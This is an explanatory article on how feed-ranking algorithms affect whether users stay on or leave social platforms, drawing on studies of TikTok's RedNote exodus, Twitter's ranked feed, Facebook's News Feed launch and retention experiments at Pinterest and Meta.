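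RedNote was a severe test of whether recommendations can solve the newcomer's problem, because most of the arrivals knew nobody there and could not read Chinese. They posted greetings and pictures of their cats under hashtags such as #HelloFromAmerica, and strangers replied. They did not try to bring their existing audiences with them. For a few days the app gave them both something to watch and people to talk to.

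Feng, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Refugees of the Digital Space*, searched RedNote for phrases such as "TikTok refugee" and identified 1,299 users based in the US. Most stopped posting within weeks. The group's daily posts peaked at 2,106 on 19 January, when TikTok went offline for about half a day, and began to fall once it returned. The group published 64 posts on 4 April, and the number then settled at a low level.

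Posts fell 97%, from 2,106 on the busiest day to 64 on the quietest day that followed, but that doesn't mean 97% of the people left. The sample leaves out anyone who joined and never posted about the move. Feng and colleagues counted users as inactive if they posted fewer than three times during one of the study's periods, and concluded that most had not kept up their activity. It is unknown how many still opened the app.

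Several things may have brought them back to TikTok. The law had not removed it for good, and they were used to it. RedNote also restricted what they could post. *Discipline and Resistance* (2025) describes RedNote as a "short-term shelter" for this reason, and quotes a user who said that much of what TikTok allows is banned in China. Newcomers could reach an audience through RedNote's recommendations, but they still had to follow its rules and do without friends who had never joined.

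Even on the day TikTok was offline, most people didn't need a new platform. Facebook gained the largest share of the time they would have spent on TikTok, followed by Instagram and YouTube, even though RedNote was then at its peak. Compared with the same hours on earlier weekends, Americans used Instagram 58% or 72% more, depending on the measure, and Facebook 10% or 12% more. Many already had accounts on those apps, which by then had feeds much like TikTok's.

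### The reasons people remember

The court case and the holdouts measured behaviour. The broadest evidence on why people join or leave platforms is a survey by Solomonik and colleagues, who asked 1,000 Americans to draw their whole history on social media. They recruited participants through a market research panel and matched the sample to the US census and income distribution. Participants were aged 18 to 79 (average 44.6) and received $2.95 for a task that took about ten minutes.

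Participants added platforms to an online workspace and connected them with arrows. For each arrow, they chose a reason from a list and could add a comment. Under the instructions, moving to a new platform didn't have to mean giving up the old one, so an arrow may mean that a participant left a platform or only that they started using another as well. Of the arrows, 5.7% went from Facebook to its companion app, Messenger.

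People listed an average of 5.3 platforms, and nearly half the combinations of platforms were unique to one person. They recorded 3,533 moves, though the paper also gives the total as 3,553. The most common moves were from Facebook to Instagram (9.5%) and from MySpace, an early social network, to Facebook (8.6%).

Popularity was the most common reason, at about a fifth of all moves, split almost evenly between popularity with the public and popularity with friends. Communication with friends accounted for 7.1% and communication with family for 3.4%. Enjoyable content was one option, and the appeal of a platform's features, including its feeds, messaging and posting, was another. A person who liked TikTok's recommendations could have chosen either of these, or popularity.

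The written comments contain more about algorithms, but the researchers analysed the comments for themes and did not count how many people mentioned each one. The themes differed by generation.

| Generation | People | Moves | Main themes | Comments bearing on feeds and content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boomers (born 1946–1964) | 203 | 517 | Familiarity, family, withdrawal from hostility | One accused Facebook of manipulating feeds for its own purposes |
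| Gen X (1965–1980) | 303 | 1,039 | Trust and personal interests | Some left over censorship; others wanted more detailed content on YouTube or Reddit |
| Millennials (1981–1996) | 298 | 1,190 | Different platforms for different purposes | Some preferred Instagram's more enjoyable posts |
| Gen Z (1997–2012) | 196 | 782 | Control and well-being | One wanted more control than an algorithm allowed |

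The researchers conclude that Gen Z actively shaped what it saw and resisted algorithmic pressure, but they print little evidence about algorithms specifically. They quote one participant, P640, who wanted "more control over the content I was seeing", and repeat the quote when discussing Reddit. The other Gen Z comments are mostly about anxiety, hostile posts, or a preference for reading or longer videos. Those may be good reasons to change platforms, and a different algorithm might have helped with some of them, but they aren't requests for control over ranking.

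Gen Z also used TikTok more than the older groups, and 8.6% of their moves were to TikTok. One Gen Z participant, P042, called its scrollable short videos "unmatched" when they were new, but later quit the app because it was "very annoying". Others left because they found it too political or a waste of time. A feed can therefore be the reason someone joins a platform and later contribute to their leaving.

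Another participant complained of having no control over Facebook's algorithm and preferred Instagram. That comparison would be harder to make now, because by January 2025 Americans were spending most of their time on Instagram watching recommended videos and only 7% of it looking at friends' posts.

The survey is large, but it provides limited evidence about TikTok because participants seldom mentioned it. Many of the moves they reported happened before For You feeds existed. The researchers also warn that nostalgia and later opinions of a platform can bias what people remember.

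### Separating the feed from its popularity

Even if people remembered exactly why they joined a platform, their answers would not show how much recommendations contributed, because the feed can make a platform popular. Suppose 100 people join a new app because they enjoy its recommendations, and then 150 of their friends join because everyone seems to be using it. In a survey, 60% of these users would give popularity as their reason for joining. But if the recommendations had been poor, the first 100 might not have stayed and their friends might never have joined.

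Recommendations can also get too much credit for a platform's growth. Advertising, a celebrity or a news story may bring in a crowd whose posts then improve the recommendations. Members would truthfully praise the feed, although the same algorithm would have had little to recommend without the crowd. On RedNote, publicity about the US TikTok ban brought the crowd, and hashtags and recommendations helped the newcomers find one another.

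A platform could separate some of these effects by randomly giving new accounts a personalised feed, a feed of generally popular videos or a feed of followed accounts, and then counting how many in each group were still active after three months. The closest published experiments, the Reels holdout and Kalra's trial of a random feed, tested existing users. In both, people with personalised recommendations were less likely to leave. It's reasonable to expect the same of newcomers, who have fewer friends on the platform to keep them there, but the effect could be much larger or smaller.

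Any effect of personalisation also begins after the first videos. At the viewing pace Baumann and colleagues assume, their bots spent between half an hour and an hour on TikTok before the feed shifted toward the bots' interests. Someone who skipped the choice of categories and gave up after ten minutes would have seen mostly popular videos. Their first impression of TikTok would have depended on what other users had made and liked, and hardly at all on how well TikTok could predict their taste.

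## Why a feed that raises use can still lose users

When companies or researchers switched ranking off, people used the platform less, and in Kalra's experiment slightly more of them left. But when a company compares two rankings, the one people spend more time on may also lose more users, because a ranking can lengthen each visit and still give people less reason to come back.

### Two invented feeds

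Suppose a platform with 1,000 users is choosing between two feeds. With Feed A, each user spends 30 minutes a day on the platform and 2% of users leave each month. With Feed B, each user spends 27 minutes a day and 1% leave each month. These figures are invented, and the table is based on constant rates, no new users and 30-day months.

| Months since the start | Users on A | Users on B | Minutes a month on A | Minutes a month on B |
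|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900,000 | 810,000 |
| 6 | 886 | 941 | 797,000 | 763,000 |
| 10 | 817 | 904 | 735,000 | 733,000 |
| 11 | 801 | 895 | 721,000 | 725,000 |
| 24 | 616 | 786 | 554,000 | 636,000 |

B's monthly total overtakes A's after about 10.4 months, when 27 × 0.99ᵗ exceeds 30 × 0.98ᵗ. B takes nearly two years to make up its earlier shortfall in minutes.

A two-week test would pick A, because its users would be spending 11% more time. By then A would have lost about ten of its 1,000 users and B about five, a gap that could easily arise by chance. The choice matters more when new people join. If 20 people joined each month, feed A would stay at 1,000 users, because it loses 20 a month, while feed B would grow towards 2,000.

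The result depends heavily on how much the two rates of leaving differ. If B lost 1.9% of its users a month instead of 1%, its monthly total would take more than eight years to overtake A's. So the example shows that a short test can pick the wrong feed, but not that companies often make this mistake.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) offers a mathematical explanation of why a feed that people use more can also lose more users. It compares a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host can't tell from this whether the guest wants more chips or hopes the host will take the bowl away.

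In this model, each user has two selves. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, based on how worthwhile a visit is likely to be. The impulsive self reacts to one post at a time. If a post appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stop.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| v̄ | The average value of a post to the reflective self while it is still interested |
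| W | The value of spending the same time on something else |
| q | The chance, after each post, that the reflective self is still interested |
| p | The chance that a post appeals to the impulsive self |

Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness", after food that makes people want one more bite.

A visit has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is still interested. This lasts 1/(1 − q) posts on average, and each post is worth v̄ − W more than the alternative. In the second, the reflective self has had enough but the impulsive self keeps scrolling. This lasts p/(1 − p) posts on average, and each one costs the user W. Adding the phases together gives:

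posts per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value of a visit = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value of a visit to the user is negative, the user doesn't visit. The platform can measure how long a visit lasts but not its value to the user.

Suppose v̄ is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9. The reflective self is then interested in ten posts per visit, and the platform can choose how moreish its content is.

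| p | Posts per visit | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 14.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.85 | 0 (a visit would last 15.7) | A visit would be worth −0.7, so the user stays away |

As p rises, the company sees visits lengthen from 10 posts to almost 15 and then stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey". They note that people who publicly announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the most engaged users.

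Longer visits can also be a good sign. If the platform left p at 0 and raised q from 0.9 to 0.92, a visit would last 12.5 posts and its net value would rise from 5 to 6.25. Raising p to about 0.71 instead would also produce visits of 12.5 posts, but their net value would fall to 2.5.

Moreish content may also be better content. Suppose each increase of 0.1 in p raises v̄ by 0.04. The net value of a visit then rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, but falls as p increases further, and the user quits when p reaches about 0.9. Time spent keeps rising after p passes 0.5, even though more compelling posts no longer help the user.

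Under the same formula, a rival could take users from a feed they spend a lot of time on. If a new app raised W from 1 to 1.1, a visit to the feed with p = 0 would still be worth 4 and the user would stay, but a visit to the feed with p = 0.8 would be worth −0.4 and the user would leave, even though visits to that feed had been 40% longer than visits to the feed with p = 0.

The model assumes that past scrolling doesn't affect what a user wants later, so it leaves out habit and addiction. It also assumes that people can estimate fairly well what a visit will be worth. Someone who always expects to scroll for five minutes but stays for forty could keep visiting, and regretting it, for years.

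The exit is sudden because the model has only one user. People on a real platform value their time differently, so they would reach their limits at different points and churn would probably rise gradually. Network effects can also keep someone on a poor feed by making the alternatives less valuable.

### What happens when toxic posts disappear

Experiments that hide toxic posts test whether content people dislike can still hold their attention. For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter ads, to install a browser extension that recorded their use of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After two weeks, the extension hid toxic posts, comments and replies from a randomly chosen group for six weeks without telling them.

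A classifier predicted what share of readers would call each piece of text toxic, meaning rude or unreasonable enough that it might make someone leave a discussion. The working paper gives the cut-off for hiding text as 0.3, but *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), a ProMarket article by one of the researchers, gives 0.2. The extension hid 7% of the text that the group would have seen, which reduced the average toxicity of what they saw by 73%.

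Hiding toxic posts reduced time on Facebook by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9.2%, and lowered a combined measure of engagement on all three platforms. Use should have risen if toxic posts were driving people away. Participants spent 1.8 minutes a day more, an increase of 22%, on 38 related websites where the extension didn't hide posts. Most of the extra time went to other social media, such as Reddit. A platform that hides toxic posts when its rivals don't may therefore lose some of its users' time to them.

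Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 4,120 people. Participants who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, although this earned them nothing extra. Participants then said how much they would want to be paid to read similar posts in future. There was weak evidence that they wanted more for a hateful post than for a similar neutral one. Profanity made no significant difference to the payment they wanted, and they found the profane post more entertaining than the neutral one.

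Like the potato chips, the hateful post attracted people, who clicked on it but may have wanted compensation for seeing more like it. But six weeks is too short to show whether a less toxic feed would eventually keep more people. About 11% of participants dropped out of the main experiment, at similar rates in both groups, but people who dropped out may have kept using Facebook.

Other experiments have changed how people feel without greatly changing how long they stay. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), a browser extension showed some X users fewer posts hostile to political opponents. These users reported less anger and sadness while using the feed, but the effect did not last beyond the experiment. Their time on X did not differ significantly from the control group's, though The Decoder reported a slight fall in time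 and likes in *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*.

Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes a two-month experiment with a feed that gave less space to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. Participants saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform as much as before.

The alternative rankings that Stray and colleagues tested slightly increased time on X, but participants who saw them reported slightly worse recent experiences on the platforms than the control group did, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of the decline came from two rankings, one that added news and one that promoted posts contradicting political stereotypes. The researchers suggest that negative news and challenges to people's assumptions can be unpleasant. Because the survey score combined Facebook, Reddit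 and X, the people who spent more time on X may not be the ones who enjoyed it less. The results do show that rankings designed for the public good can make a feed less pleasant.

### Twitter's ranking and what its users wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports the most direct comparison between a platform's ranking and its users' stated wishes, made in February 2023. The researchers asked 806 American Twitter users to install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranked feed would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each came from, and answered for each tweet whether they wanted to see others like it.

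Twitter users rated tweets from the ranked feed only 0.06 standard deviations higher than tweets from the chronological feed. They rated the ranked feed's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower, and those tweets expressed much more anger. Twitter had found in its own tests that the ranked feed increased time spent, so people were spending more time on a feed they barely preferred overall and whose political tweets they liked less.

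Milli and colleagues also sorted each person's tweets by that person's stated preferences. This feed was happier and less partisan than Twitter's, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Ranking by stated preferences may therefore please people partly by showing them less disagreement.

The ranked feed made people both happier and angrier than the chronological one did, and the rise in anger was more than twice as large. Before the study, the researchers had predicted that it would make people happier and less angry, reasoning that platforms test their rankings for retention and that pleasant feelings should bring people back. The results suggest that a feed can pass a company's retention tests without being pleasant.

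Participants in the audit judged ten tweets per feed on a single occasion, and the audit did not track who later left. Like the X trial, it recruited only regular users. Twitter's ranking has also changed several times since.

### Feed fatigue and the intention to quit

Research on feed fatigue, the tiredness, irritation or boredom that people feel after too much social media, deals more directly with leaving. *Social media fatigue and discontinuous usage* (Liu, Mohamad and Azlan, 2025) combined 107 studies with 57,865 participants in total and found a medium-sized association between fatigue and cutting back or stopping.

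Much of this research measures intentions, which people may never act on. An earlier meta-analysis by Chen, Sun and colleagues, *Are Fatigued Users Fleeing Social Media?*, recorded whether each study measured intention or behaviour, and several had measured only intention. Surveys of current users may err in the other direction, understating the effect of fatigue because they miss anyone who has already quit from it.

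Some studies define quitting narrowly. In *From information quality to episodic discontinuation intention*, an experiment on browsing, a one-unit rise in emotional fatigue went with a 0.385-unit rise in participants' wish to stop. The researchers warn that this is a wish to pause the current session, not to leave the platform for good. Someone who is tired and puts the phone down for an hour may be happier with the app after the break.

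Users often complain about repetition. People interviewed for *Understanding users negative emotions and continuous usage intention in short video platforms* (2024) said that their feeds recommended too much of the same thing, which made watching increasingly boring. But *WatchLens* (2026) reports a small experiment with 1,000 popular short videos in which participants had longer sessions and more total watch time when the recommender suggested videos similar to the one they had just watched than when it suggested more varied ones. After a varied suggestion, people went back to the main feed more often, but they were about equally likely to leave the app with either version.

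"Leaving" in that experiment meant ending a visit, and the test was too brief to detect boredom that builds up over months. A company relying on such a test would choose the similar videos and could later receive the complaints about repetition. Some recommenders try to avoid this. *Modeling User Fatigue for Sequential Recommendation* (2024) describes one that estimates when a user is tiring of a subject. In an online test, it showed fewer videos of the same category in a row. The researchers inferred from the mix of videos and users' interactions with them that fatigue had fallen. This is a reasonable inference, but it doesn't show that more people stayed.

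AI-generated posts, a newer source of complaints, present a similar problem. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) examined nearly one million LinkedIn posts. Posts written with AI help received more engagement than other posts by the same author, partly because they more often asked readers to respond. The researchers suggest that AI may be making individual authors more successful while making the platform worse overall. They did not measure reader satisfaction, and because the study was observational, it can't show that AI caused the extra engagement. But a feed that rewards engagement would presumably show more of these posts, whether or not people enjoyed them.

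There is little evidence that AI-generated posts make people leave a platform. *Perceived AIGC saturation and AI content fatigue on short-video platforms* is a survey study of whether tired viewers are less willing to keep watching AI-generated videos. Those viewers could stop watching such videos and still use the app for everything else.

Straight Arrow News interviewed people who were stepping back from social media for *In 2025, Americans 'detoxed' from social media. In 2026, they're quitting altogether*. One person blamed "AI slop" (low-quality AI-generated material). The article also cites Pew Research Center surveys in which the share of US adults using social media was still growing in 2025, with only Snapchat and X declining among the platforms measured. Those surveys count anyone who uses an app at all, so they would miss people who had cut back without quitting, and they were done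 too early to capture any wave of departures in 2026.

### Do platforms already rank for retention?

Companies can reasonably reply that they earn nothing from people who have left, so they have a strong reason to optimise for retention and the data to do it. If a feed raised time spent but lost users, they would see it in their tests and drop it.

In their workshop report, Cunningham and colleagues describe daily active users as a typical company-wide goal. Participants generally believed that ranking by quality as well as engagement improved long-term retention. In 2012, YouTube switched from maximising clicks to maximising a combination of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell in the short term, but the company reported that retention rose in the long term.

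But the report also shows why mistakes can go uncorrected. Experiments that decide whether to launch a feature typically run for one or two weeks and measure things such as clicks and posts seen. Teams then compare their results with a holdout group after six to twelve months. In the invented example above, a check at six months would still favour A if the company counted minutes, and B only if it counted users.

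Facebook removed several quality measures, including those against clickbait, from the feed rankings of a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most metrics and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. Cunningham and colleagues don't say how many had left, so the drop may have come from people who stayed and used Facebook less. A one-month test would have misled Facebook about the long-term effect.

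Companies can't simply rank posts by whether they will keep a user for another year. Pyla, Jain and colleagues (2026), who studied the image-sharing platform Pinterest, explain that people's returns are rare, delayed and only partly dependent on any earlier recommendation. Their paper, *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, describes a system that identifies behaviour within a visit that predicts later returns, and rewards recommendations that lead to it. The system consistently improved retention-related measures in Pinterest's tests, and the company now uses it in its main feed, search and notifications. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes another Pinterest system, which favours posts that users are likely to save and come back to. It improved long-term retention in an experiment on 24 million users.

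In a Meta study, *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked users of a large social media platform, after a recommended video, how likely they were to return to see more posts like it. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries. A model that already used detailed records of behaviour predicted whether a person would return the next day with 78% accuracy, and adding that person's answer raised the accuracy to 83%. Adding answers about whether the video was worth their time, or matched their interests, did not significantly improve the prediction.

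The researchers then used these predicted answers in the platform's ranking for 14 days. "Not interested" clicks fell by 2.6% and reports of posts by 1.4%, so people seem to have liked the feed better. Sessions per user, the study's measure of retention, rose by 0.03%. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that neither a next-day prediction nor a two-week test establishes long-term value to users.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that Facebook now ranks Reels partly by how people are likely to answer when asked whether a video matches their interests. In a test on more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta says retention also improved, but gives no figure.

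Bakhshi and colleagues found that the question did not help predict who would return. Both findings could be true, since one person's answer may reveal little about their plans while thousands of answers help the system choose better videos for everyone. Without knowing the size of the retention gain, outsiders can't tell how much the better ratings affected whether people left.

People sometimes open a recommended item out of curiosity, realise they don't want it and carry on for a while anyway. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2024) calls this tolerance. Most recommenders count it as interest, but in surveys of 6,644 and 3,864 people, participants described it as a recurring source of frustration and wasted time. In records from shopping and short-video platforms, it was also associated with lower activity. When the researchers changed the training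 data for a video-sharing platform with millions of users so that its system no longer treated tolerance as interest, next-day retention rose by up to 0.67%.

That result is the best published evidence that a feed can lose people by misinterpreting their attention. But the figure is the largest of several gains, and it measures whether people came back the next day. The fullest attempt in these papers to reduce churn itself comes from a job-matching site, not social media. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) reports that the site's users were more likely to leave if they had too few matches, so the site gave those users a small boost in its ranking. Fewer of them left, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

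The published tests support part of the companies' reply. Large platforms do try to raise retention, and they can raise short-term return rates slightly while giving people a feed they like more. But the tests don't show that companies have found the ranking that keeps the most people, and Cunningham and colleagues report that there is no agreed way to find it. Testing every combination of ranking weights would take too many large, long experiments, and past data mixes the effect of the ranking with differences between users.

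Retention is also an imperfect measure of satisfaction. Zou and colleagues point out that people may return out of habit or because they have no better alternative. These users count as retained, just like those who enjoy the app, but they may leave when a better one appears.

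## How users explain feed algorithms and why changes provoke protest

Users can't see the data companies collect on how people use a feed, or the predictions and weights that order their posts, so they have to guess why the feed looks the way it does. Researchers use the term "folk theory" for a user's informal explanation of how an algorithm works and what it will do. When a platform announces a new feed, people judge it by their folk theories before they can try it. Several changes have set off large protests this way, but the protests have been poor predictors of how many people would leave.

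### Seeing the posts but not the rules

When a close friend's posts disappear from a user's feed, the user can't tell why from the feed alone. The friend may have stopped posting, the user may have scrolled past so many of the friend's photos that the model now predicts little interest in them, or the company may have changed a weight in the ranking algorithm. Asking the friend would show whether they had stopped posting, but not whether the user's scrolling or the company's change was responsible.

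People explain feed algorithms using whatever evidence they can find. DeVito's *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms* (2021) divides this evidence into what comes from the platform itself, including users' own experiments, and what comes from outside, such as news reports. People also pool what they notice. Register, Qin and colleagues studied 1,100 posts and comments on a Reddit forum about Instagram, where users tried to work out how its algorithms behaved, what they were being punished for and what they could do about it.

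TikTok users often assume that a video's engagement, the time of posting and the number of hashtags affect how widely TikTok recommends it, according to research cited in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025). TikTok itself says that engagement does. But someone who posts in the evening may get more views because more people are online then, and wrongly conclude that the algorithm favours evening posts. Other users doubt that TikTok's "Not Interested" button works as described, as *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) notes.

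Publishing the rules doesn't end the guesswork, as the trade article that misread X's reply weight showed.

Folk theories also go out of date. DeVito imagines a woman who uses Facebook to keep in touch with both her local queer community and her intolerant family. She believes Facebook sends posts to people who seem interested in the subject, so she labels her queer posts clearly to keep them away from her relatives. This works for a month, but then Facebook changes something and it stops working, with no explanation on the site.

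In a seven-week study of 25 LGBTQ+ users, DeVito found that people's responses to platform changes depended on how elaborate their theories of how the platform worked were and how they felt about it. The study counted any change that users perceived, even if the platform hadn't made it, because people adapt to what they believe has happened and sometimes protest against it.

### When a change breaks an expectation

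Researchers developed the expectation-confirmation model to explain why people keep using a technology. In this model, people compare how the technology performs with what they initially expected it to do for them. They are satisfied and keep using it as long as it meets those expectations, and become more likely to give it up when it no longer does. Later versions of the model add enjoyment, ease of use and how well the technology suits the task.

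People who already use a feed mostly expect it to keep working as it does now. Research on resistance to new technology suggests that people judge a change by how it would affect the technology's place in their lives, and resist it if it threatens something they value. They mind more if switching to something else would be difficult and if they had no say in the decision.

A change can improve a feed by the company's measures and still make people angry. Someone who uses Twitter to follow football matches needs the newest posts first. A ranked feed that puts an hour-old joke above the latest goal is worse for this person, even if most other users enjoy the joke.

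### Facebook's News Feed in 2006

Facebook had no feed before September 2006. Users visited their friends' profiles one at a time to see what had changed. On 5 September, Facebook began showing those changes together on each user's home page. By that Friday, more than 745,000 people had joined a Facebook protest group that a student had started 72 hours earlier, according to Time.

Facebook had only about 10 million users when it launched News Feed, according to a discussion among the people who built it (Ingram, 2016, *How Facebook's Most Hated Feature Became the Future of the Company*). One of them, Ruchi Sanghvi, said about 10% of users had threatened to delete their accounts or boycott the site.

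The users were objecting to a loss of privacy, not to ranking. *Privacy as information access and illusory control* (Hoadley, Xu and colleagues, 2010) reports a survey taken at a large US university a month after the feed launched, which included 172 Facebook members. At first, 68% of the members had reacted negatively, and 29% very negatively. Friends could already find everything the feed showed, and two-thirds of the members agreed that the same information had only become easier to get. Before the feed, 58% said, it had taken some digging to notice a change to a friend's profile, and 78% said it was easy afterwards. The feed broke users' expectation that only people who went looking would see their updates.

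None of the 172 members surveyed reported closing an account because of the feed, though about half had changed their privacy settings and 55.5% had become less willing to reveal information about themselves. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone who had closed an account would no longer have been a member. Even if the survey could have included such people, finding none among 172 would be compatible with a departure rate of up to about 1.7%, or 170,000 people across Facebook.

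Time reported no significant boycott and said membership had risen every day since the launch, but less than a week had passed. Facebook also gave the protesters much of what they wanted. Hoadley and colleagues say it took the feed down, spent two days adding privacy controls and then brought it back. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, apologised. So nobody knows how many protesters would have carried out their threats if Facebook had changed nothing. By 2016 more than 1.5 billion people were using the feed every day.

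### #RIPTwitter

In early February 2016, BuzzFeed News reported that Twitter would soon replace its chronological feed with one that ordered tweets by their relevance to each user. People responded by protesting under the hashtag #RIPTwitter.

DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz (2017), in *Algorithms ruin everything*, collected 250,482 tweets that used the hashtag between 5 and 10 February. Removing retweets and non-English tweets left 102,827, from 71,171 accounts. Student coders sorted a random 10,050 of these by hand, according to the feeling expressed, the type of reaction and any theory of how the algorithm would work. Coders who checked one another's work agreed well, with Cohen's kappa between 0.78 and 0.85 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The researchers then trained software on the hand-coded tweets to classify the rest, with similar results. The figures below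 come from the hand-coded set.

In that set, 68% of tweets were negative, 31% neutral and 0.77% (77 tweets) positive. A hashtag announcing Twitter's death was bound to attract critics, so the researchers also searched for hashtags that people use to praise Twitter. They found little praise, and much of it was sarcastic.

The table gives the types of reaction as shares of the tweets that expressed one.

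| Reaction | Share |
|---|---|
| Anger or frustration without details | 31.2% |
| Comments on the hashtag itself | 14.5% |
| A specific feature or use that the change would spoil | 12.8% |
| Twitter is copying another platform | 11.9% |
| Resignation | 8.9% |
| Confusion about what was happening | 6.2% |
| Attachment to Twitter as it was | 4.7% |
| Twitter is ignoring the features people have asked for | 4.2% |
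| Waiting to see | 3.4% |
| Twitter is doing it for money | 1.5% |
| The change would fix a problem | 0.6% |

People who named a specific loss often mentioned live events and breaking news. One imagined Twitter showing cat pictures before news of an earthquake. There was no category for leaving, and the closest was resignation, which covered people who thought the change was inevitable, some of whom were looking for another platform. Some of the angry tweets may also have threatened to quit, but leaving doesn't appear to have been a main theme even at the height of the protest.

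Only 23.1% of the hand-coded tweets, 2,321 in all, contained any theory of the algorithm.

| What the algorithm would do | Tweets | Share of theories |
|---|---|---|
| Affect the timeline in some unspecified way | 778 | 33.5% |
| Replace chronological order | 713 | 30.7% |
| Work like another platform's algorithm | 113 | 4.9% |
| Favour popular tweets or accounts | 270 | 11.6% |
| Show what Twitter wanted people to see | 266 | 11.5% |
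| Show what it judged relevant to the user | 181 | 7.8% |

In 717 tweets, about 7% of the sample, people suggested that the algorithm chooses posts by popularity, relevance or what Twitter wants. Most of the other tweets with a theory treated the algorithm as an outside force that would spoil the timeline. People may have known more than they wrote, since tweets were limited to 140 characters and researchers who ask users directly how a feed works have heard more detailed theories.

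Specific theories about the algorithm tended to go with specific complaints. Among tweets with a theory, 68.5% of those that accused Twitter of wanting money said the algorithm would show whatever Twitter wanted people to see. Among tweets that were simply angry, the most common theory (46.7%) was that the algorithm would do something unspecified.

DeVito and colleagues suggest that a person's theory of the algorithm may shape their reaction, but they note that people may have started with a complaint and then found a theory to fit it. The link is also uncertain because the coders read both the complaint and the theory from the same short tweet, and someone who calls ranking "ALL $ making" has expressed both at once.

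### The same fears about Instagram

Instagram announced on 15 March 2016 that it would start ranking its feed, and users revived the joke as #RIPInstagram. Mahnke, Grunnert and Tarp (2017), in *#RIPINSTAGRAM*, analysed 8,645 comments from Twitter and Instagram. They drew up categories from the tweets, then revised them while coding the Instagram comments. They call the results "counter-narratives" because users were rejecting Instagram's story that ranking would improve their experience.

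Two members of that team, Grunnet and Tarp, had already studied 531 tweets from the first two days after the announcement. Their paper, *your feed is now controlled by a capitalistic, populistic dictatorial algorithm!*, quotes users on four similar themes, which the table matches to those of the larger study.

| Counter-narrative in the larger study | What users feared | Example from the tweets |
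|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic hegemony | An algorithm would control what people saw | "it's not enhancing, it's controlling" |
| Violation of user autonomy | Users would no longer choose for themselves | "don't tell me what to see" |
| Prevalence of commercial interests | Advertisers would crowd out friends and small accounts | "great for advertising but terrible to follow friends & family" |
| Deification of the mainstream | Popular posts would bury everything else | "all I will ever see in my newsfeed are puppies and food" |

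The fears about popularity and commercial influence closely resemble those in the Twitter study. People on both platforms were describing a feed they hadn't used yet, and some may have been basing their expectations on what they disliked about Facebook. Their complaints are good evidence of what they valued in a chronological feed, but can't show how people would feel after a month with the new one.

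### What happened at Twitter

Twitter made its ranked feed the default for all users in mid-March 2016. According to *Twitter's Feed is No Longer Live* (Morris, 2016), the company said that the share of people opting out was in the "low single digits". In its next letter to shareholders, which VentureBeat quoted, Twitter said that about 2% had opted out and that users with the new feed were posting more tweets, retweets, replies and likes. Jack Dorsey, the chief executive, later said that fewer than 2% had opted out.

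Twitter was describing its own product to investors and didn't publish the size of the gains. But the gains fit its long-running holdout experiment, in which people without the ranked feed saw fewer posts.

User growth stayed weak. Twitter averaged 310 million monthly users in the first quarter of 2016, up from 305 million in the previous quarter (Fortune, 2016). The table compares each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, using figures from a later shareholder letter (Twitter, 2017).

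| Quarter | Growth in monthly users | Growth in daily users |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2016 | 3% | 3% |
| April–June 2016 | 3% | 5% |
| July–September 2016 | 3% | 7% |
| October–December 2016 | 4% | 11% |
| January–March 2017 | 6% | 14% |

Daily use of Twitter grew much faster than its number of monthly users, which suggests that existing users were coming back more often. Ranking may have helped, but Twitter credited marketing and ordinary growth as well as more relevant feeds and notifications, and the US presidential election fell in the same period.

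Slate's *Twitter's New Order*, written a year after the protest, judged that the algorithm had neither saved nor killed Twitter. The company told Slate that every measure of engagement and attention had gone up, but again wouldn't say by how much. Twitter had struggled for years to keep new users, and a ranked feed that solved that problem should have clearly increased monthly users, but there was no clear increase in 2016.

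### Why the protests were a poor guide to departures

The 71,171 protesting accounts in the hashtag study amounted to about one in every 4,400 of Twitter's monthly users. If all of them had quit, the monthly total would have fallen by 0.02%, far too little to notice in a quarter when it rose by 5 million. Twitter's growth figures therefore rule out a mass departure, but they can't show whether the protesters stayed.

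Facebook's protest was much larger relative to its user base. The group's 745,000 members made up more than 7% of Facebook's users, so if most of them had left at once, the loss would probably have exceeded the number of new sign-ups. But joining the group took one click on Facebook itself, and most members probably never meant to leave.

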